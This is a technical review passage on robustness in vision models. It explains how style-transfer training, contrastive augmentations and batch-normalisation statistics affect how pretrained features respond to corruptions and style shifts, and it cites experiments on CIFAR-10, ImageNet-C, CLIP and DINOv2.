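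|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 43.7% | 58.8% | 55.3% | 61.2% | 41.3% |
| + stylised | 61.9% | 64.4% | 57.5% | 66.6% | 34.5% |
| + stylised, filtered | 45.8% | 64.2% | 57.1% | 66.4% | 36.9% |
| + paintings | 49.8% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 64.2% | 43.9% |
| + paintings, filtered | 45.0% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 63.7% | 41.2% |

On the materials task, stylised images raised accuracy under noise by 18.2 points, but only 2.1 points of that gain remained after filtering. Lin and colleagues conclude that nearly invisible high-frequency patterns, probably left by the style-transfer software, account for most of the protection against noise. This conclusion fits their second task, which covers seven object classes, less well, because 14.9 of the 23.3 points gained under noise remained after filtering. On both tasks, the gains under blur, weather and digital corruptions hardly changed, so those gains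 do not depend on the hidden patterns.

Lin and colleagues also argue that paintings protect against noise mainly through patterns people can see. Their results on materials do not support this well, since filtering the paintings removed most of their 6.1-point gain. On the object task, filtering did no harm.

Adding stylised images to the training photographs lowered accuracy on new photographs by 6.8 points in the materials task and 5.1 in the objects task. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to viewpoint and lighting because it trains on each scene twice, once as a photograph and once restyled. Adding paintings, which show different scenes, raised accuracy by 2.6 points for materials and 2.9 for objects.

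## What each pretraining method teaches the features to ignore

Training on stylised images or paintings changes which cues a network depends on. The training objective also changes these cues, because it determines which differences between images raise the loss. Contrastive training is the clearest case, since its designers must choose in advance which changes to an image should not affect the features.

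### How two views of one image produce invariance

Contrastive training matches two altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch of K. Write zᵢ and zᵢ′ for the network's output vectors for the two views of image i, and sim for their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss for image i, known as InfoNCE, is

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

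The sum runs over all K images in the batch. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. This loss is the same cross-entropy used to train a linear probe, except that each image is its own class.

Suppose a batch holds a frog and a truck, τ is 0.5, and the first view of the frog has a similarity of 0.9 to the frog's second view and 0.1 to the truck's. The frog's loss is then 0.18. If the augmentation turns the frog's second view purple and the vectors encode colour, the similarity between the two frog views falls. At a similarity of 0.5, the loss doubles to 0.37. Training lowers it again by changing the weights so that the vectors depend less on colour.

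If every image had the same vector, both views of an image would always match, but all the similarities would be equal. The loss would then be log K, which is no better than guessing. The vectors must therefore differ between images, using information that both views share.

So contrastive training pushes features to drop whatever the augmentations vary and to keep some of what they leave unchanged. If the augmentations never rotate an image, both views of a tilted photograph have the same tilt (unless one is mirrored), and encoding the tilt helps match them. Contrastive training without rotation can thus make features more sensitive to rotation.

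### SimCLR's augmentations and the CIFAR-10 results

The source code of TorchGeo, a software library for satellite images, includes an adapted copy of SimCLR's augmentation list and the original colour settings. SimCLR crops and flips images, changes their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in 80% of views, turns 20% of views grey, and applies Gaussian blur. It does not rotate images. The next table compares these settings with the alterations that Ngweta and colleagues used to test their CIFAR-10 probes.

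| Alteration | Strength in the test | Range in SimCLR's usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | factor of 0.3 | factor of 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Saturation | factor of 5 | factor of 0.2 to 1.8, plus grey views |
| Blur | σ = 0.3 | σ from 0.1 to 2 |
| Rotation | 15° | none |

The list fits the SimCLR probe's small drop on low-contrast images and its large drop on rotated ones. The drop was also small under high saturation, even though a factor of 5 is far outside the usual training range. Perhaps training with grey views made the features depend little on saturation at any strength.

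It is unconfirmed whether Ngweta and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 SimCLR model on blurred views. They used a public reimplementation, GitHub's *SimCLR*, and reimplementations do not always use the same augmentations as the original. The documentation gives a default network, batch size and temperature but no augmentations.

Another of their measurements gives some reason for doubt. For each alteration, they found the single feature whose value correlated most with whether an image had been altered. The correlation for contrast was 0.49 in the supervised features and 0.09 in the SimCLR features, and for saturation it was 0.64 and 0.12. For blur it was 0.32 and 0.30, so SimCLR training seems to have hidden blur little better than supervised training did. The probe's loss on blurred images may be small only because the blur was light. A single feature is a crude measure, though, since the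 correlation for rotation also fell, from 0.75 to 0.37, yet both probes lost about the same accuracy on rotated images.

### A theorem on separating content from style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea that augmentation removes style. It treats each image as x = f(c, s), where c is the content factors, s is the style factors, and f is the process that renders them as pixels. An augmentation leaves c unchanged, changes some of the style factors at random, and renders the image again. Content may influence style, as when a hare's coat matches its surroundings.

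An encoder g then turns each image into n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of content factors. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared difference between the encoder's outputs for an image x and its augmented version x̃. H is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over their range. InfoNCE approximates this kind of objective when the batch is very large. By the theorem, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum has the form g(x) = h(c), where c is the content and h is invertible. Its output contains all the information about content, and no information about style beyond what the content implies.

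The result needs several conditions:

- The rendering process f is smooth and invertible, so two different combinations of content and style never produce the same image.
- Practically every combination of content and style has some chance of occurring.
- Each style factor has some chance of changing, either alone or with others, and can move continuously around its old value.
- The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, and training reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data.

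The proof starts from an encoder whose outputs depend only on the content and are spread evenly. This encoder is optimal because it has zero disagreement and the highest possible entropy. Any other optimal encoder must also have zero disagreement, so its output can depend only on content. If the output depended on a style factor, some augmentations would change it and raise the disagreement above zero. The encoder must also keep all of the content, because merging different contents would spread the outputs less evenly and lower the entropy.

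Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked this on simulated data with five content and five style factors. They predicted the factors from the trained encoder's outputs and scored the predictions by R², the share of variation explained. Content scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four versions of the test. Style scored 0.07 when all factors were independent and every style factor changed, but 0.80 in the version where content influenced style. That high score is compatible with the theorem because content then predicts part of the style.

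### Why real augmentations fall short

A test on images worked less well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations, colours and lighting. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss and eight outputs, changing only the augmentations between runs, and then predicted each property from the outputs. The class column below appears to show accuracy, where guessing would give 0.14. The other columns show R².

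| Augmentations | Object class | Object position | Background colour | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

None of these augmentations changes the object's class, so under the theorem's conditions the features should have retained the class in every row. With crops alone, they mostly lost it. This is probably because a crop leaves the background colour intact, and this colour differs enough between images for the network to match most views with little information about the object's shape. Colour distortion removed this shortcut, and the class became almost perfectly predictable from the features.

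The experiment is better evidence about augmentation than the CIFAR-10 comparison because it kept the network and images the same. When training combined crops and colour distortion, the features lost information about background colour but kept much of the information about rotation. This resembles the CIFAR-10 result, but only loosely, because the objects here turned in three dimensions while the CIFAR-10 test tilted flat pictures.

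Changing the hidden factors directly and rendering the image again preserved the class every time, with a score of 1.00, so the problem comes from altering finished images. Rotating an image moves the object as well as turning it, so style factors change together, which may violate the third condition. Colour distortion produces colour combinations the renderer could never make, and the features may encode patterns in this extra variation instead of the class. Real training also uses a limited number of images and may stop at a suboptimal solution.

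In the simulations, an encoder with more outputs than content factors used the spare outputs for style, because this raised the entropy. Nobody knows how many content factors a photograph has, so the right number of outputs is also unknown.

SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which converts φ(x) into a shorter vector (64 numbers by default in the code on GitHub). After pretraining, users discard the head and train their probe on φ(x), the 512 numbers that the ResNet-18 produces. The head can remove style that φ(x) still contains, so the features may not be invariant even if the head's output is perfectly invariant.

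### Style can survive in mixed form

A second theorem leads to a less hopeful conclusion about style. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. As Ngweta and colleagues summarise the result, under certain assumptions about how the factors are distributed, InfoNCE training recovers all the factors z behind an image up to a rotation:

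φ(x) = Rz

Here R is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. It is applied to the feature vector, not to the image. Since R can be any orthogonal matrix, a single feature need not correspond to a single factor.

With one content factor c and one style factor s, a rotation by 45° gives two features:

φ₁ = (c − s)/√2 and φ₂ = (c + s)/√2

If an alteration raises the style s by 1 and leaves the content c unchanged, φ₁ falls by 0.71 and φ₂ rises by 0.71. Their sum divided by √2 is still exactly c, so a linear classifier could in principle read the content without any interference from style. A probe trained on clean images may not find that combination, however. Ngweta and colleagues based their model of entangled features on this theorem, and a later section examines it.

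The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Zimmermann and colleagues let any factor vary between the two views, and the features retain all of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues hold the content factors fixed and give the encoder only enough dimensions to represent those factors. Real features probably fall in between, with some style factors mostly removed and others mixed with the content.

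### Adding an explicit penalty

ReLIC (Mitrovic et al., 2020) is designed to enforce invariance more directly. It assumes a causal model in which content and style both shape the image but only content affects the label. Changing the style should therefore not change predictions from a good representation, and augmentations stand in for these style changes.

For each image, the contrastive loss already computes a probability for every image in the comparison set, namely the probability that it is the matching one. ReLIC computes these probabilities under two different pairs of augmentations, p and p′, and penalises any difference:

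total loss = contrastive loss + w · KL(p, p′)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they agree. The constant w sets the strength of the penalty.

The extra KL term matters because InfoNCE depends only on the probability of the correct match. Suppose the model gives a cat picture's own second view a probability of 70% under both pairs of augmentations. Under one pair, most of the remaining 30% goes to another cat, and under the other, to a dog. The contrastive loss is the same for both pairs, but the KL term penalises the difference between their predictions. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that if predictions about individual images are invariant to style, predictions about broader classes such as "cat" are too, and that minimising the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee such invariance. They also report that the penalty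 makes features of the same class cluster more tightly, which should help a linear probe.

Pretrained on ImageNet, ReLIC matched the best self-supervised methods of the time on clean images and did significantly better on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Mitrovic and colleagues also report an absolute error reduction of 4.9% over a supervised baseline in their robustness tests. Like the mCE, that figure can also reflect better accuracy on clean images, so ReLIC's lead over methods with similar clean accuracy is better evidence that the penalty improves robustness.

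The gain on ImageNet-R is more surprising, because crops and colour changes do not turn photographs into cartoons. It suggests that invariance to simple alterations can carry over, at least in part, to changes of rendering. However, the causal model simplifies reality by assuming that content and style are independent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow the two to be related, as when a hare matches its background.

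### Labels, hidden patches and captions

Supervised pretraining has no term that compares two views. Any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether it is the shape of a cow or the grass under it. Augmentation can still add pressure towards invariance. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, give the exact form for a linear model with weights V and squared error. The average loss over all augmented copies of n images equals

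(1/n) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Vmᵢ‖² + Tr(VΣVᵀ)

Here yᵢ is the label of image i, written as a vector, mᵢ is the average of the image's augmented copies, and Σ describes how much the copies vary in each direction. The second term grows when V puts more weight on directions in which the copies vary. Training on recoloured images therefore discourages a supervised network from relying on colour, as it does in SimCLR.

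Masked reconstruction discourages invariance. To fill in the hidden door of a red car, a masked autoencoder must predict red pixels, so its features must keep the colour and brightness of the visible patches. Van Assel and colleagues add that training on pixel error favours features that explain most of the variation in the image, which are often of little use for telling classes apart. This may be why such networks usually need fine-tuning to compete.

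CLIP learns from variation that no standard augmentation supplies. A photograph, a cartoon and a soft toy can all have captions that mention a dog, and training moves the features of all three towards similar text. But captions also name the medium, so the features must encode style to match one picture with "pencil sketch of a dog" and another with "photo of a dog". We cannot tell from the objective alone which effect is stronger, so we have to look at the benchmarks in a later section.

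### Predicting features or pixels under irrelevant noise

Van Assel and colleagues also worked out when it is better to predict features than pixels. They use the term "joint-embedding" for methods that compare features with features, such as SimCLR and DINO. Their theory covers linear models and data with a few useful components and others that are pure noise. The augmentations include noise of the same kind as in the data, with α² times its variance, so a larger α makes them target the irrelevant variation more strongly.

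With unlimited labelled data, supervised training learns to disregard the noise for any α, because it sees the same label with many different noise values. Neither kind of self-supervised training can rely on data alone, since both need α to exceed a threshold. The thresholds are easiest to compare with one useful component of variance a and one noise component of variance v. Let the other augmentations add variance t to the useful component and none to the noise. The general formulas then reduce to

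joint embedding: α² > t/a

reconstruction: α² > v(a + t)/a² − 1

Only the second threshold depends on v. With a = 1 and t = 0.5, joint embedding always needs an α² above 0.5. Reconstruction needs no matching noise when v is 0.5, but needs an α² above 5 when v is 4. The thresholds are equal when v = a, so reconstruction is the safer choice when irrelevant variation is weaker than the useful signal, and joint embedding is safer when it is stronger. Intuitively, a network that predicts pixels must account for strong noise to keep its error low, while one that predicts features can leave it out.

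Van Assel and colleagues tested deep networks by measuring linear probe accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, under three ImageNet-C corruptions. The table includes BYOL, a self-distillation method like DINO. Each cell gives the accuracy at severity 1 and severity 5.

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL (ResNet) | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |
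| DINO (ViT) | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| MAE (ViT) | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |

MAE loses about twice as large a share of its accuracy as the other two methods. The comparison with DINO is more informative because both use a ViT. MAE's larger loss fits the theory, but the theory concerns noise already in the pretraining data, while in earlier sections the images were altered only at test time. The drops in the table are also mild for severity 5, which suggests that these networks may have been trained on corrupted images. If so, the results show how well each method learns from such images, and are weaker evidence of how well features from clean pretraining withstand a new corruption.

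The same distinction explains why supervised training does so well in this theory yet produced the CIFAR-10 features that suffered most from low contrast. A network learns from labels to ignore a variation only if it occurs in the training images and is unrelated to the label. Ordinary ImageNet photographs rarely have as little contrast as the altered test images, so training on more of them would probably not have helped.

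### The cost of an invariance

An invariance that helps with one task can remove information needed for another. Suppose two species of flower have the same shape, but one is yellow and the other blue. Pretraining with colour distortion treats a yellow flower and its blue copy as the same image, which moves the two species closer together in feature space. This does little harm on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are broad categories such as frogs and trucks. But a probe that has to name the species may lack the only cue that separates them, and training the probe on flowers cannot restore that cue because the backbone is frozen.

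In the experiment with rendered objects, features trained with crops and colour distortion explained at most 2% of the variation in background colour and only about 30% of the variation in the object's own colour. In SimCLR, φ(x) may retain more of this information because it is taken from before the projection head.

Adding rotation to SimCLR's augmentations could protect its features against tilted images, but it involves the same trade-off. In the rendered images, training with rotation as the only augmentation reduced the R² for object rotation to 0.05 and for object position to 0.17, so tasks that depend on an object's position would suffer as well as those that depend on its orientation.

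Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging, where what looks like style to the designer may be a symptom. They also point out that style often correlates with the label and can then improve accuracy. Using content alone is best if style may change in arbitrary or hostile ways at test time, but discarding style reduces accuracy if the test images resemble the training images. The right set of invariances depends on the task and the expected shift, and the person who pretrains a general-purpose backbone usually knows neither.

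## Stored normalisation statistics in a frozen network

Along with its weights, a pretrained ResNet stores the mean and variance of its internal activations on the pretraining images, and uses them to rescale its activations on every later image. If a change in style or a corruption shifts the activations, the stored statistics no longer match them. Researchers can test how much accuracy is lost to this mismatch by recomputing the statistics on altered images, which requires no labels or training.

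### What batch normalisation stores

Most ResNets use batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced to speed up training. It works on one channel at a time, a channel being all the responses of one filter:

y = γ(r − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here r is a response, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β, which set the scale and centre of the result.

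During training, the network computes the mean μ and variance σ² over all positions in all images of the current batch, and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses these stored averages instead, so that an image's features do not depend on the other images in the batch. A frozen backbone therefore normalises every image with the statistics of its pretraining images.

### How the error passes from layer to layer

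Reducing an image's contrast to 30% of its original level shrinks an edge filter's responses by the same factor. Suppose the filter's channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 1, with γ = 1 and β = −0.5. After normalisation, ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

| Response to the clean image | Output | Response at low contrast | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
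| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

β stays constant as the responses shrink, so the stronger output falls to 7% of its clean value and the weaker one falls to zero. If the responses follow a bell curve, the channel's average output falls from 0.20 to 0.006.

Suppose a filter in the next layer adds up ten independent channels like this one. On clean images its sums have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, and the network stores these values. On low-contrast images the mean sum is only 0.06. After normalisation with the stored values, the responses have a mean of about −1.5 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.1 instead of 1. The filter's output therefore has the wrong centre as well as the wrong scale of the first channel, and both errors pass to the next layer.

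Recomputing the statistics on low-contrast images would stop the error in the first layer. The measured standard deviation there would be 0.3, and dividing by it would restore the clean values. The correction is less exact for filters whose weights don't sum to zero, because their responses also shift by an amount that depends on each image's average grey level.

### Recomputing the statistics on corrupted images

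Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C. They gave each network batches of n unlabelled images with the same corruption and severity, and mixed the batch's statistics with the stored ones:

μ = (Nμₛ + nμₜ)/(N + n)

Here μₛ is the stored mean and μₜ is the batch's mean. The variance follows the same rule. N acts like the number of imaginary pretraining images added to the batch, so N = 0 discards the stored statistics. The method doesn't change any weights. Like the other experiments in this section, these used whole classifiers with their original last layer, not separately trained probes.

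Recomputing the statistics lowered the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 65.0 with batches of eight images, and to 62.2 with all 50,000. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% with the full set. The mCE also fell for all 25 ImageNet-trained architectures compared, often by about 10 points. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020), a concurrent paper, reported an mCE of 60.3 for its own ResNet-50 with recomputed statistics.

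These results give a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy lost to corruption is due to stale statistics. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on clean images and loses 36.9 points on corrupted ones. Recomputing the statistics recovers 11.5 of those points, or 31%. The share was 23% in Burns and Steinhardt's test of a ResNet-50, and their smaller network recovered half its loss on CIFAR-10-C. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since recomputing slightly lowers accuracy even on clean images.

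Schneider and colleagues also measured how far the statistics moved. For one channel, the squared distance is

d² = (μₜ − μₛ)²/σₛ² + (σₜ/σₛ − 1)²

Within each family of corruptions, this distance, averaged over the network, rose almost in line with the error rate. It still predicted the error that remained after the statistics were recomputed. Corruptions that move the statistics furthest therefore tend to do damage that a new mean and variance cannot undo.

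Nado and colleagues found that the correction has to start early in the network. When they recomputed the statistics of only the last batch-normalisation layer in a CIFAR-10 network, the results were worse than with stored statistics throughout. By that layer, the errors of all the earlier layers had accumulated.

### Newer tests on older kinds of network

Recent studies confirm the gain, though still on small convolutional networks. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 85.6%. The gain averaged 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for digital corruptions and 4.6 for weather.

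Accuracy fell in seven of the 75 cases, all of them mild: three severities of brightness change, two of fog, the mildest contrast change and the mildest defocus blur. The network already scored at least 90% in these cases, so there was little to correct. The losses were small, for example 0.8 points on the mildest brightness change.

*Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. At severity 3, averaged over 19 corruption types, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.1%. It rose by 18.1 points on the contrast corruption, which fits the arithmetic above, and by 17.9 points on Gaussian noise, but fell by 0.8 points on defocus blur. Rescaling the responses cannot restore the fine detail that blur removes.

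### Which shifts the correction fits

Burns and Steinhardt compared several kinds of shift. They also recomputed the statistics on test images altered by the crops and flips used in training, but still classified the unaltered images.

| Test images | Stored statistics | Recomputed | Recomputed with training augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
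| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% |

ImageNetV2 is a test set newly collected with ImageNet's original procedure. Its images are harder for the network but have no new texture or style, so the stored statistics still fit. Recomputing the statistics on ImageNetV2 reduced accuracy mostly because of a mismatch in augmentation: the stored statistics came from cropped training images, and the recomputed ones came from uncropped test images. With the augmentation added, recomputing raised accuracy by 0.6 points instead of lowering it by 2.3.

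Burns and Steinhardt explain the pattern by the kind of change that recomputing the statistics can reverse exactly, which is one that turns every response r in a channel into ar + b, with the same a and b for all images and positions. Changes in texture or local image statistics often come close to this. The style-transfer method AdaIN also works through means and standard deviations, and Burns and Steinhardt suggest that recomputing is a kind of reverse style transfer, back towards the training images.

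Their result on Stylized ImageNet supports this only weakly. The 43% relative gain they stress recovers only 3.1 of the 69 points lost. One likely reason is that each picture has the style of a different painting, so no single a and b fit them all. ImageNet-R also mixes many styles, and Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 improved on it only from 36.2% to 40.1%. By the same reasoning, the correction should work better on the restyled ImageNet sets from the probe experiments, because each uses one style throughout.

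Mixing corruptions also removes most of the benefit. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, recomputing the normalisation statistics lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

The correction can also fail when every image changes in the same way but only in part of the frame. Burns and Steinhardt painted a wide black border on CIFAR-10 images, leaving the central quarter of the area visible. Accuracy was 65.0% with stored statistics and 52.5% with recomputed ones. The border changed the channel's mean, and correcting for this wrongly rescaled the responses to the untouched centre. Rotation that leaves black corners could cause a milder version of this problem, so recomputing may help less with rotated images than with low-contrast ones.

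### Small batches and unbalanced classes

A batch's statistics depend on both the content of its images and how they were altered. Differences in content average out in a large, varied batch but not in a small one. The table gives Schneider and colleagues' mCE for ResNet-50, which is 76.7 with stored statistics alone.

| Images in the batch | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
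| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Giving a single image as much weight as the stored statistics makes ResNet-50 worse than AlexNet, which scores 100. With N = 16, even one image helps. For eight images, the best value Schneider and colleagues tried was N = 32, which gives the stored statistics 80% of the weight. *SPeaR* (2026), a newer adaptation method, does best on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with an equal mix at every batch size from 4 to 256. It also adapts the network in other ways, so its best mix may differ from theirs.

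The statistics can come from images other than those being classified. Nado and colleagues computed them on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, with only a marginal loss in performance. A system that receives images one at a time can instead keep a running average of the statistics. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes MixNorm, which combines such an average with estimates from the current image.

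A large batch does not help if its classes are unbalanced. Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this with two equally common classes whose values on one feature are normally distributed around −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that splits them at 0 errs on about 2% of each class. If seven-eighths of the test images come from the lower class, the overall mean drops to −1.5, even though neither class's images have changed. Moving the mean back to 0 adds 1.5 to every value, which shifts the lower class's centre to −0.5 and raises its error to 31%.

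On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy with recomputed statistics fell below 50% when all the test images came from one class, but it stayed high when Burns and Steinhardt kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours that occur in every class, while the average response of a late layer depends more on which classes are present. A network used with a fixed camera that mostly photographs one kind of object would therefore need to keep the stored statistics in its late layers.

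### Less to gain after broader pretraining

Recomputing the statistics can be useless or even harmful when a network was pretrained on large and varied data. Schneider and colleagues found that it lowered the mCE of ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, from 66.6 to 56.7 when the network was trained on ImageNet alone, but only from 51.7 to 51.6 when it was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. In a larger model with the same pretraining, the mCE rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that recomputing worsened the performance of a network trained on 300 million additional images. They suggest that such a collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics fit corrupted images better than statistics from a small test batch do.

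Contrastive pretraining may have a similar effect. Recomputing the statistics lowered the mCE from 72.4 to 68.0 for a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLRv2, a successor to SimCLR, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. This is a much smaller gain than the supervised network's 14.5 points. Recomputing made the SimCLRv2 ResNet-152 slightly worse.

This could help explain why low contrast harmed the supervised CIFAR-10 probe so much more than the SimCLR probe. Both ResNet-18s normalise with stored statistics, but SimCLR's would come partly from low-contrast views if it was trained with its usual augmentations. Recomputing both backbones' statistics on the low-contrast test images would show how much of the gap comes from the stored statistics.

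### Vision transformers have no stored statistics

ViTs normally use layer normalisation, which stores no means or variances. For each patch, it subtracts the mean of the numbers that represent the patch and divides by their standard deviation. Learned constants then rescale the result, as in batch normalisation. The calculation is the same in training and in use, and it does not depend on other images.

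If an alteration scales every number in the list to 30% of its value, layer normalisation undoes the change almost exactly, but it cannot undo a change in the numbers relative to each other. For example, it turns (4, 2, 0) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the alteration raises only the first number, to 7, the result is (1.36, −0.34, −1.02), so all three values move. The later layers then receive unusual values, while their weights stay fixed as pretraining fitted them to the usual ones.

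Mehrbod and colleagues tested a ViT-Base fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has no stored normalisation statistics to become outdated. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C still fell from 71.3% at severity 1 to 40.6% at severity 5. Adjusting each channel's values so that their percentiles matched those on training images raised accuracy at severity 3 from 60.0% to 63.8%. Corruption thus shifts the distribution of a transformer's internal values too, but correcting the shift recovered much less than the 11.5 points that ResNet-50 gained from a new mean and variance.

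Schneider and colleagues also trained two ResNet-50s without batch normalisation, one with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, and one with no normalisation layers. Their mCEs were 72.4 and 72.0, lower than the ordinary network's 76.7 but well above the 62.2 it reaches with recomputed statistics, so removing the stored statistics eliminates only a small part of the weakness. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the internal shift still occurs in such networks but is harder to correct because the weights absorb it.

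## Which feature directions and layers are most exposed

Networks without stored statistics also lose accuracy on corrupted images, so stale statistics cannot be the only cause. A more general approach is to run an image x and each altered copy x′ through the same frozen backbone φ and compare the feature vectors. The length of the displacement φ(x′) − φ(x) measures how much the alteration changed the features, and its direction shows which features changed together. A direction is exposed if an alteration moves feature vectors far along it.

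### How far the features move

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured this movement in six large backbones, four from CLIP and two from DINOv2. They scaled every feature vector to length 1, which turns each image into a point on a sphere, and altered each image at five evenly spaced strengths. They then summarised how far apart the versions of an image lay. One of their measures uses the two versions that differ most:

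(1 − smallest cosine similarity between two versions) / 2

The other, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the versions. Both measures are 0 if the alteration leaves the features unchanged. They differ most when the versions scatter in all directions. If three versions point 120° apart on a circle, the smallest cosine similarity is −0.5 and the cosine measure is 0.75, but DivergenceRadius is 1. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius because it reaches its maximum in such cases. Ordinary alterations never scattered the features that far, and the two measures led to the same conclusions.

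The table gives the average DivergenceRadius on ImageNet images for two backbones with the same architecture and size. The angle in brackets is the largest possible between two versions of an image at that radius.

| Alteration | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.038 (4°) | 0.084 (10°) |
| Defocus blur | 0.146 (17°) | 0.108 (12°) |

DINOv2's features hardly moved under JPEG compression but moved almost four times as far under defocus blur, while the difference was much smaller for CLIP. Neither backbone was steadier across all nine alterations. DINOv2 moved less under JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, fog, Gaussian noise and glass blur, and CLIP moved less under defocus blur, elastic distortion and frost.

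Architecture made a more consistent difference. Among the CLIP backbones, ViT-B/16 features moved less than ResNet-50 features, and ViT-L/14 features moved less than those of ResNet-50×64, a much larger ResNet. This held for every alteration and on all three datasets. Since all four backbones were trained the same way on captioned images, this is fairly good evidence that ViT features are steadier than ResNet features.

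Features from the larger CLIP models generally moved further than those from the smaller ones, but features from DINOv2's ViT-g/14, with 1.1 billion weights, moved less than those from its ViT-L/14, with 304 million. Liu and colleagues suggest that the families may differ because CLIP was trained on images with captions and DINOv2 on images alone. This is little more than a guess, because the comparison covers only two pairs of CLIP models and one pair of DINOv2 models, but the results do show that a larger backbone is not always steadier.

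Fröhling's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *An Empirical Analysis of the Embedding Space of the DINOv2 Vision Transformer*, covered more alterations with the much smaller DINOv2 ViT-S/14. Features moved further as ImageNet-C corruptions became more severe. Noise and blur moved them further than weather and digital corruptions did, though individual types varied greatly. The new photographs in ImageNetV2 changed the features little, and the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R changed them more. The pictures in these two datasets have no originals, so Fröhling compared whole classes instead.

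### Displacement and accuracy

Accuracy usually falls more when an alteration moves the features further. Liu and colleagues compared the average DivergenceRadius with the average accuracy drop across their nine alterations, using zero-shot classification for CLIP ViT-L/14 and a linear probe for DINOv2 ViT-g/14. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.94 for CLIP and 0.89 to 0.93 for DINOv2. Within a single alteration, images whose features moved further were less likely to be classified correctly.

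The relationship between radius and accuracy loss is not exact. For CLIP on ImageNet, defocus blur produced the largest radius, but glass blur reduced accuracy more. Some displacements evidently harm accuracy more than others of the same length.

A small displacement can be a sign of useless features. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues continued training CLIP to give JPEG-compressed images the same features as their originals. The loss had no term to preserve CLIP's original features. The radius fell to 0.01, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 0.16%. A network can meet that training goal by giving nearly every image the same vector.

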